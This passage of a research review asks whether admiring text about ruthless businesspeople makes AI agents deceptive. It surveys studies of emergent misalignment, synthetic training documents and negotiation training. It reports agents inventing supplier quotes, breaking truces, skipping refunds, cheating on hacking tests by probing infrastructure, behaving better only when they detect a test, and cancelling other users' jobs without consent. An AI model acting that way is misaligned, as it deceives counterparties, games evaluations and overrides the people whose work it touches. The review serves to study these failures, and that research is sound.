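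A cleaner way to measure the return on lying would be to copy a run just before the agent emails a supplier. One copy would send the lie, the other would truthfully request the same price, and both would run to the end of the year. Fish and colleagues used a similar method on their pricing agents. Repeating this for many emails would give an average value for a lie that didn't depend on comparing different models. The results would still apply only to simulated suppliers, because a real wholesaler can ask to see a competing quote that a buyer claims to have, and may remember a buyer who made one up.

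The answer would also help with the question about training text. If lies are worth thousands of dollars a year, an agent trained by reward in a similar environment could learn to tell them without any help from stories about tycoons. If they are worth almost nothing, an agent that keeps telling them probably learned to do so some other way.

### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs has since moved the contest from simulation to the real world. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), models from several developers think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Their ideas include Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and Santa Picked Up.

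None of the businesses is close to a million. In an early tally of fifteen, all were losing money, with twelve sales and a loss of $2,742 between them. None had made more than four sales. Same Day Funeral Programs had the largest loss, $503 on two sales.

These figures measure profit rather than conduct, and an agent with no customers has no opportunity to refuse refunds. MMM-Bench will be more useful for judging ruthlessness if sales pick up. Its customers are real people who can complain to their bank or post a bad review, so an agent that lies to them faces penalties that Vending-Bench lacks. The agent also can't excuse its conduct by saying that nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 came close to using that excuse when it reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

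## Whether text can change a model's character

Experiments with simulated businesses show how agents behave, but not where they learned to behave that way. To test whether training text is responsible, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model's behavior changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test of praise for ruthless winners, for example by training one model on admiring profiles of cheats and another on disapproving ones. The evidence therefore comes by analogy from experiments with text about exploitative people, villains and badly behaved AI systems.

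### Text about people who exploit others

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come closest. They had a model write four matched sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles and forum threads, about how people use AI chatbots. The sets cover the same tasks but give the users different motives. In the documents about literature reviews, for example, prosocial researchers make findings accessible to the public, while antisocial ones leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the other two sets, users advance their own careers fairly or just want to finish the task. Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set of 12,358 documents. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.)

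One of their tests was a fishing game. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each agent's task is to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can fish indefinitely.

Five agents that had not been trained on the special documents sustained the lake's fish stock for all 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of them with a model trained on the antisocial documents, none of the 15 groups lasted the full year, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial replacement caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. It privately planned to mislead the others in every run, and it exceeded its own promised catch in 82% of the months that followed a promise. With a prosocial replacement,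 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

This closely resembles the broken pacts on Vending-Bench, and the text that produced it was about people. But the documents present exploitation as common rather than admirable. A model that expects everyone to cheat might take extra fish before the others do. That could explain the large first catch, but it poorly explains the false apologies to agents that were keeping to 10 tons.

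Another test suggests that the antisocial models had learned something specific about people. Each model could send any part of $10 to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner returned little, the antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They weren't always more suspicious than the original model, though, since they sent strangers more money when they had no record to go on.

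When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning text, the model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Praise for ruthless winners probably makes up much less than 1% of a real pretraining corpus, although nobody has measured it.

The same method would suit the tycoon question if modified so that all the documents reported the same lies and profits, and only the writer's verdict differed between the sets.

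### Text about AI systems

Kumar and colleagues trained a finished assistant on their documents, whereas the tycoon theory is about pretraining. Tice and colleagues did vary the pretraining text, but their documents were about AI systems rather than ruthless winners.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. First, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a tempting situation with one good and one bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the current AI's goals. For each of 2,671 questions, other models wrote thousands of synthetic documents in which an AI made either the good choice or the bad one. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, to test whether what the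 models learned carried over to new situations.

One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The rest were trained on ordinary text plus the synthetic documents, which made up either about 1% of the text throughout training or half of the final billion tokens only. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the questions that had matching documents. The prompt described the post-trained models only as AI assistants.

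| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, since each question has two options. The ordinary model's 44.7% may therefore mean that it often had no clear preference, rather than a tendency toward misconduct. But guessing can't explain 73.5% or 0.9%, so text can push a base model strongly in either direction. The effect extended to questions without matching documents, where the models that saw documents at the end chose the bad action 67.9% and 0.6% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary model.

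Post-training weakened the effect of bad-AI documents much more than that of good-AI documents. A model given bad-AI documents at the end of training scored 28.8 points worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but only 6.5 points worse afterwards. A model given good-AI documents throughout training scored 35.5 points better than the ordinary model before post-training and 28.6 points better afterwards. The model given bad-AI documents throughout training even ended up 14 points better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. These results are a problem for the tycoon theory, which assumes that the harmful effects of training text survive post-training.

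The same researchers also gave their models TRAIT, the personality test that includes Machiavellianism. Before post-training, the model trained on good-AI documents scored lower on Machiavellianism than the ordinary model. Post-training removed most of the differences between models.

Fiction worked less well than articles. Models trained on versions of old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion chose the bad action far more often than models trained on article-like documents. The articles may have worked better because they closely matched the test questions, or because most of a story's words go to plot and scenery. Biographies and novels about tycoons would have the same disadvantages, but a strategy manual might not.

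Adding good-AI documents slightly lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers didn't repeat them, and some of the drop may be due to chance.

These models were too small to work as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of good-AI documents, a second on about as many tokens of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned from examples and from reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

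On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On more realistic chat tests, the order mostly disappeared. The good-AI model did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, and the bad-AI model did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on every chat test, so training on stories about AI misconduct may help whether or not the AI in the story gives in to temptation. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on the agent tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

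OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They used one kind of document at one stage of training, and 340 million tokens may be too few. The researchers also didn't check whether the models behaved well because they recognised the tests. Even so, the results are a better guide to how commercial agents would behave than multiple-choice answers from a small model, because commercial agents go through this kind of reinforcement learning.

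### Many characters in one model

When text changes a language model's conduct, one explanation is that it brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. This explanation is called the persona selection model. Researchers can look for such characters with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits.

To find the vector for evil, for example, they prompt a model to write about someone who means harm and then about someone harmless. They average the model's internal activity in each case and subtract:

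v = average activity (evil) − average activity (harmless)

If v really captures the trait, adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while it writes should make its answers more evil.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour in copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points in its pretraining. They found the first usable ones after 0.22% of the training. The vector for evil soon reached full strength, while the one for humour barely worked by the end. Vectors from early copies also worked on the finished assistant. Training on preferred answers made the assistant harder to push toward evil or flattery, and the reinforcement learning that followed made little further difference.

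Post-training therefore doesn't erase the villain character. But the researchers had to push the model to bring it out, so their result doesn't show that the character influences ordinary answers. The four traits also didn't include ruthlessness in business. Researchers could test for that more directly by computing a vector from text about deceitful and honest traders, then checking whether an agent's internal activity shifts along it when the agent invents a supplier's quote.

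### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A small amount of fine-tuning can bring out a bad character without anyone directly changing the model's internal activity. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On the persona account, someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious than a competent helper, so training on such code shifts the whole model toward malicious characters.

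Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. They found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This is some of the best evidence that a model's misconduct can draw on such characters.

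The same 2026 paper proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. If so, part of the misconduct comes from that damage rather than from the model adopting a villainous character, which would make emergent misalignment a weaker analogy for the tycoon theory.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested text about villains directly. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful. They then identified internal features that could cause such answers on their own. Most of these features involved pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles, traits that also fit a ruthless tycoon.

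Next, they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did.

This is the most direct evidence against the tycoon theory, because the documents were real web text about ruthless characters, but it isn't conclusive. Vetter and colleagues chose the documents for how strongly they activated certain features, not for whether the writer admired anyone, and a short round of fine-tuning is much less training than pretraining on a whole genre. The results do suggest that format matters a great deal. A model can learn how an assistant behaves from answers to users' questions, but not from stories about villains, which show only how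 villains behave.

Fine-tuning on very short answers can change a model's character. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on 36 items from Machiavellianism questionnaires, each with the answer that a highly manipulative person would give. On average, the models then endorsed 54.0% of harmful actions that both rule-based and outcome-based ethics reject, up from 22.3%. In a game where a lie earned the liar money at someone else's expense, they lied 48% of the time, up from 34%. Training a model to approve of manipulation can therefore affect its choices, at least in short hypothetical cases. But these models learned to express approval in their own voice, which training on a tycoon's biography doesn't require.

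### From human characters to the model itself

A story about a human winner can change an AI agent only if the model applies what it learned about a person to an AI, even though a ruthless tycoon is very unlike a polite assistant. The effect also has to be strong enough to show when such stories are a small part of the training text, and it has to survive post-training.

Some of these conditions have good support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments with stories that contain only human characters. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. The advice is helpful in all but 100 stories, in which someone insults the adviser, who stays friendly but slips in harmful advice. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless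 stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

Another experiment conveyed a character's preferences only through narration. The advisers in the stories all gave good help with spreadsheets, but their body language showed that they enjoyed the work in some stories and disliked it in others. Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time with the stories showing enjoyment, 16% with those showing dislike, and 43% with neutral narration. A biographer's tone might influence a model similarly, although the attitude in this experiment was the character's, not the narrator's.

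The assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. The researchers mixed stories about both kinds and gave each group a different odd habit, such as talking about bees or crows when someone tells them not to do something. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. This suggests that a hostile tycoon would have little influence on an assistant, while a charming, knowledgeable mentor who explains how he tricked his suppliers might have much more.

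An agent's instructions could also make it act more like the tycoon. When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed, and it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often. The human name and the profit target in Vending-Bench's instructions might make an agent act like business people it has read about, including ruthless ones, even if the same model wouldn't do so as a chatbot. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model on stories about ruthless traders and compare its honesty under Vending-Bench's instructions with its honesty under a chatbot's.

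Human characters may influence a model nearly as much as artificial ones. In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not affect the assistant significantly more than stories about people. Kumar and colleagues found that text about people could do more harm than text about AIs. They fine-tuned a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AI and put it in the fishing game. Five of its 15 groups lasted the full year, while none did with the model trained on text about exploitative people. The bad-AI model also hardly ever planned to mislead the others.

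Dilution is a bigger problem for the theory that writing about tycoons teaches models to admire ruthlessness. *Story Imprinting* found that characters' habits transferred much less when a base model was trained on stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text, but simple habits survived mixing with ordinary chat conversations. The stories were also short and artificial, with the same kind of character doing the same thing thousands of times. Real writing about tycoons is much more varied, and much of it condemns them.

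These results don't fit the persona selection model very well. A story about a stranger who often mentions bees gives a language model no information about what sort of character the assistant is. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the language model copies what a character did in a similar situation. On this view, an agent could use a tycoon's trick in a negotiation without becoming ruthless in general. That would fit Opus 5.5, which lied to suppliers but refused to collude.

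None of these experiments varied whether the narrator approved of the character, so they can't show whether praise makes any difference.

Text can change a model's decisions even when it contains no character for the model to copy. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained open models on documented cases of how people, nature and AI depend on one another. They then asked the models to divide up resource quotas under increasing pressure, ending with threats to shut the model down. Llama 3.3 70B made 70 harmful choices out of 300 before this training and none after it. A smaller model trained on similar text without the ecology did not improve. They ran the training only once for each model, and the results depended on the test. Phi-4, for example, improved greatly on the quotas but only slightly when it had to pick from a list of options.

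Business case studies might work the same way. A model might learn that lying works from accounts of profitable lies, and learn the opposite from accounts of frauds that ended in bankruptcy.

### The case for post-training

Most of these experiments fine-tuned finished assistants, so they can't show whether a lesson from pretraining would survive post-training. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it mostly wouldn't. The group is disputing the idea that stories about evil AI produce evil AI, but its argument applies equally to stories about ruthless tycoons.

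The group points out that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator. Like its developer, Claude seems to care more about animal rights than most writers on the internet do. The group also expects training on difficult tasks to have more and more influence, and to make models treat rules as a nuisance. It compares such a model to a CEO who obeys regulations only as far as he has to.

The group's main evidence is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues, who trained Claude on fake documents describing Claude as a model that constantly cheats to get high scores. It then cheated more. But even simple post-training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly reduced the cheating, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

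The AI Futures Project also cites a forecast that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of computing to 50% by 2026, but admits that it has no formal argument linking a share of computing to a share of a model's values. The link is doubtful, since Lulla and colleagues changed seven models by training them on a few dozen questionnaire answers, which takes almost no computing. Their result makes the forecast irrelevant, but it supports the AI Futures Project's main claim by showing that a little training on answers can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model also supports that claim.

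The best evidence against the objection is that Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents still made a large difference after more than two million training conversations, so pretraining text can clearly matter. But the effect of the bad-AI documents mostly disappeared, and OpenAI found that neither kind had much effect on agents after reinforcement learning. The objection is too strong as a general claim about pretraining, but it holds up fairly well against the tycoon theory.

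Later training that teaches different conduct also seems to override what models learn from documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when they learn to cheat on their tasks. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but this training didn't prevent the misalignment. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their documents about good AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment.

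A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post suggests something narrower and harder to dismiss, that a model falls back on characters from pretraining, such as Shakespeare's Iago, when a situation is unlike anything in its post-training. Negotiating a price floor with two rival vending machines may well be such a situation. The idea would fit Fable 5's behavior, since it refused to commit insurance fraud but planned a pricing agreement. It doesn't explain the lies to suppliers, because developers train their models extensively to be honest.

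## Telling the effect of the text from other causes

An agent that invents a supplier's quote may have learned to do so from text about ruthless winners. It may also lie because it was instructed to seek profit at any cost, because later training rewarded lying, because it thinks nobody in the simulation is real, or because its situation gives it an incentive to lie. Several of these causes can act at once. To learn how much one of them matters, a researcher has to change it and hold the others fixed.

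### Instructions

The explanation that an agent's instructions cause its ruthlessness is the easiest to test, because anyone who can run the agent can rewrite them. Vending-Bench's agents are instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. A researcher could run the same model with those instructions, with a plain request to make a profit, and with the plain request plus a duty to obey the law and tell suppliers the truth. If the agent stops lying under the plain request, the harsh wording was prompting the lies. If it stops only under the added duty, the model lies by default, and the instructions don't explain why.

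Nobody seems to have published this comparison for Vending-Bench, but Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, varied the instructions in a test of hacking skill. Each of 22 models attempted 23 challenges under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some cheated by searching the web for published solutions, and others by reading the answer from the test's files. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

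Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning. These increases may be due to chance, because each model's rate under each set of instructions is based on only 23 attempts, one per challenge.

Rewriting Vending-Bench's instructions would therefore probably change the agents' conduct a lot without making all of them honest. The analogy isn't exact, since breaking the rules of a test is different from deceiving a supplier. But Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, which do run businesses, also charged more under one wording of their instructions than another, though the goal in both was long-run profit.

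A large effect of instructions wouldn't rule out pretraining text as a cause, because an instruction like "whatever it takes" may work by bringing out a character the model learned from admiring stories about founders. A model trained on different text might respond quite differently to the same instruction, but rewording the prompt for a single model can't show whether it would.

### Reward

Training a model to win customers can make it less honest even if nobody rewards dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different personas, who commented on the pitches and chose one.

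El and Zou used these choices for training in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the researchers discard the loser. In a method they call text feedback, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments, which tell it something about why a pitch won. Training with text feedback lowers

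penalty = −log P(winning pitch) − Σ log P(comment)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text and the sum covers all twenty customers' comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

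Some of these pairs combine results from different models or training methods. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama won 56.3% of its contests against its untrained self, which gives the 6.3%, but the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's votes with Qwen's disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from one model and method, Qwen with text feedback. The table makes matched comparisons, using text feedback throughout. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading or false.

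| Model and task | Wins above 50% | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |

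The sales result, which is the closest to Vending-Bench, is also the weakest. With 1,024 test products, Llama's increase amounts to about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is probably not due to chance. But Llama's false posts became less common while its engagement rose, so competition for attention doesn't always lead to more falsehoods.

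We also don't know how many of the misleading pitches were lies. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. That could be a sales tactic or an ordinary mistake. The simulated customers couldn't check the claim, and El and Zou suggest that real customers might penalise claims like this.

Because each model had the same pretraining before and after this experiment, pretraining text can't explain the change by itself. It could still be the source of the tactic, because both models wrote some misleading pitches before the extra training, and rejection fine-tuning only makes a model more likely to write things it already writes sometimes.

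### Training for better deals

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide better evidence about lies to suppliers. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over goods such as rice and soap. The reward was the trained agent's share of the available gains, with nothing added for deception. GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

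Training as a buyer lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points, and training as a seller lowered the seller's by up to 0.72. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money by dealing with it. When the researchers removed the agents' messages and left only price offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so its messages were important to its success. Sellers relied more on aggressive offers.

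This shows that a reward for profit can be enough to make a bargainer less honest, at least in one small model with its reasoning turned off. It would be useful to also train a second copy against suppliers who check quotes and refuse to deal with liars. If only the copy facing gullible suppliers became dishonest, the likely cause would be the profit from lying rather than bargaining practice in general.

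*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also rewarded economic results. Its 30-billion-parameter model went from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion, and gained more than twice as much from deals as much larger models did. This result shows how much reward can improve bargaining, but not whether it makes a model ruthless, because persuasion can be honest.

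A model can be trained to get better deals without becoming rude. In August 2026, Microsoft researchers published SocialRL, a method for training small models to negotiate on a user's behalf. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that their untrained model gave in too easily. Asked to buy an item listed at $275 with a target price of $209, it opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190.

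The trained model used firm language, such as "final offer", much more often. In the buying and selling game, the share of firm messages rose from 3% to 23%, while about half of the messages were polite before and after training. In job negotiations, firm messages rose from 2% to 43% and polite ones from 35% to 40%. When two campers divided supplies, the share of polite messages rose from 16% to 59%.

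All of this is compatible with tough, fair bargaining, but a courteous buyer can still be dishonest. The share of the buyer's messages that cited market prices rose from 3.7% before training to 29.6% after it had learned from examples. The game supplied no market prices, so some of these claims were invented, a limitation Hua and colleagues acknowledge. The increase came before reinforcement learning, so the model apparently learned this bluff by imitating text. But that text was a set of negotiation examples used in post-training, and a model can copy those without learning to admire anyone.

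Training in step-by-step reasoning may also reduce cooperation. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University had models choose between keeping 100 points and putting them into a pool that the game doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for o1, a reasoning model. These models differ in other ways, but prompting GPT-4o to reason in several steps also cut its cooperation by nearly half. Longer reasoning may simply make a model more likely to work out that keeping the points earns it more.

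A model that cooperates less doesn't necessarily lie more. Among the untrained bargainers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, three reasoning models scored about 1.36 for honesty, slightly better than two Claude models with reasoning turned off (1.11 and 1.23). Different companies made the two groups, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner test would have one model run the same business before and after its reasoning training.

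### Recognising a test

Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench while running its vending machine. 新智元 reports that the model recalled from a paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how much sales change with price). *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced the original version of the test, was probably that paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It also paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks only partly explains its poor result.

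In this case pretraining text probably affected an agent's conduct, but the text was about the test itself. Comparing Fable 5.2 with an older model on Vending-Bench would mix a possible change in honesty with a change in what the models know about the benchmark.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour can change when it knows it is being tested. The task included a deliberate opportunity to cheat, called a honeypot. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

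The post describes these results as very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the other honeypots, but still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. Together, the results suggest that Fable 5.2 has learned to recognise tests of its behaviour more than it has learned to be honest.

A model will probably be more careful if it believes its behaviour is being graded, but it may be less careful if it believes nobody real can get hurt. Fable 5 seemed to reason that nobody real would be hurt when it skipped a refund because the customer was part of a simulation. A tester could separate the effects of the two beliefs by running the same business three times, once with a line saying that the simulation measures honesty, once with a line saying that it measures only profit and involves no real people, and once with neither line.

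Anthropic's audits show that models often believe they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how these choices change the model's behaviour, or even whether they make it better or worse. Without that estimate, a buyer can't tell whether the audits make the model look more honest than it is.

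Using real customers, as in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench, would remove some of the doubt, but a real business differs from a simulated one in many other ways. Telling a model that simulated customers are real keeps everything else the same, but the model may still treat them as simulated.

### Bluffing in a known game

Poker players can bluff without doing anything wrong because everyone at the table has accepted bluffing as part of the game. One could make a similar defense of an agent that lies to simulated suppliers, since it knows or strongly suspects that no supplier exists and has been told to win.

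This defence would work for a game whose rules allow deception, but Vending-Bench is presented as a business, and its suppliers haven't agreed to be lied to. Many people running a pretend shop on a training course would still quote honest prices. An employer who saw someone invent quotes there would reasonably worry about how that person would treat real suppliers.

The defence also assumes that the model can tell a game from a real business. A model that takes every bankruptcy for a test might take a real business for one too, and then lie to a real supplier. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as cheema quotes it, calls it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". By that standard, inventing a price quote in a simulation is wrong, though less so than telling the same lie to a real wholesaler.

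The defence can be tested by changing the simulation's rules. One version could allow all sides to bluff, another could forbid false statements, and a third could leave the matter open, as Vending-Bench does. A model that invents quotes only when the rules allow it is treating bluffing as part of a game. If it invents them just as often when there is no rule, it is treating the lack of one as permission. It might then also lie in real negotiations, where suppliers rarely ask the other side at the start not to lie.

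### The situation

Agents can also produce bad results because their tasks bring them into conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one person with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while a single agent achieved 64% and 32%.

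The same models played both parts, so their training text can't explain these differences by itself. The gap appeared in the other settings too. Separate Opus 5 agents competing to get four programmers' software fixes into a release delivered 81% of the achievable value, while a single agent delivered 92%.

Many of the failures came from inaction rather than ruthlessness. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the computing budget fell from 66% to 10%. But GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session on average. These sessions usually had better overall results than others, so the agents may have been trying to help the group, but they still overrode the jobs' owners.

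Opus 5 never did this, but it broke truces and colluded on Vending-Bench. Whatever it learned from text about tycoons, it did not act on it everywhere. It may have treated the other agents in the computing test as colleagues and those in the Arena as rivals, although the tests' instructions also differ. To isolate the effect of this relationship, a researcher could keep the Arena's rival machines and wording but divide the profits equally. An agent that still deceived the others would gain little by it.

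The effects of situation and instructions can be hard to separate, as another of the four settings shows. Patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. With clearer instructions, including one not to pass urgent patients off to alternatives, the separate agents succeeded 95.3% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues gave only the separate agents these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate agents would still do better if the single agent had them too.

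An agent may also respond to how the prompt describes a situation rather than to the real incentives. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes Claude agents that took so little from a shared stock, apparently to preserve it for the group, that they became insolvent. The stock could not actually collapse, and no agent's choices affected the others. The paper calls this result suggestive, because a proper test would need a simulation with a real conflict of interest. A similar experiment on Vending-Bench could have suppliers ignore false quotes without telling the agent. If the agent kept sending false quotes after many failures, the profit from lying would be a poor explanation.

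The situation can't fully explain the lies on Vending-Bench, because GPT-6 Astra stayed honest with the same kind of suppliers that other models deceived. The difference must come from something in how developers made the models.

### An order for the tests

A researcher who wants to separate these causes can start with the cheap tests and move on to the expensive ones.

1. Test the base model. It continues business emails and matched stories about honest and ruthless winners, with several kinds of narrator.
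2. Repeat the tests on copies saved during post-training, including several from reinforcement learning, to see when lying becomes more or less common.
3. Run the finished agent with different prompts and situations, changing one thing at a time. The goal can be harsh or mild, a line about testing can be present or absent, and suppliers may or may not check quotes.
4. Repeat the runs in several languages, after checking that the agent understands the rules equally well in each.
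5. Train models on corpora that differ only in how much they praise ruthless winners, give them identical post-training, and repeat the earlier tests.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, each version needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Detecting a fall from 34% to 7%, like Fable 5.2's, takes about 31 runs per version. Detecting one from 57% to 53%, like Fable 5.1's, takes about 2,420. At the $104 that a simulated year of Vending-Bench costs with GPT-6 Sol, comparing two versions would cost about $6,400 in the first case and $500,000 in the second. Copying a run just before an important email, and repeating only that email, would be far cheaper.

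The table shows what each cause would predict if it acted alone.

| Cause | Base model | During post-training | Changed prompt or situation | Other languages | Less praise in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise in the text | Favours ruthless winners | Lying persists or fades | Some lies remain with mild goals | Lying varies with local writing | Fewer lies |
| Instructions | Few lies without harsh wording | No steady trend | Lies stop with mild goals | Little change | No change |
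| Reward | Few lies | Lying rises in reinforcement learning | Some lies remain with mild goals | Little change | No change |
| Belief about tests | No clear pattern | Changes as the model learns to spot tests | Lying changes with a line about testing | Little change | No change |
| Situation | Few lies without a conflict | No steady trend | Lies stop when they can't pay | Little change | No change |

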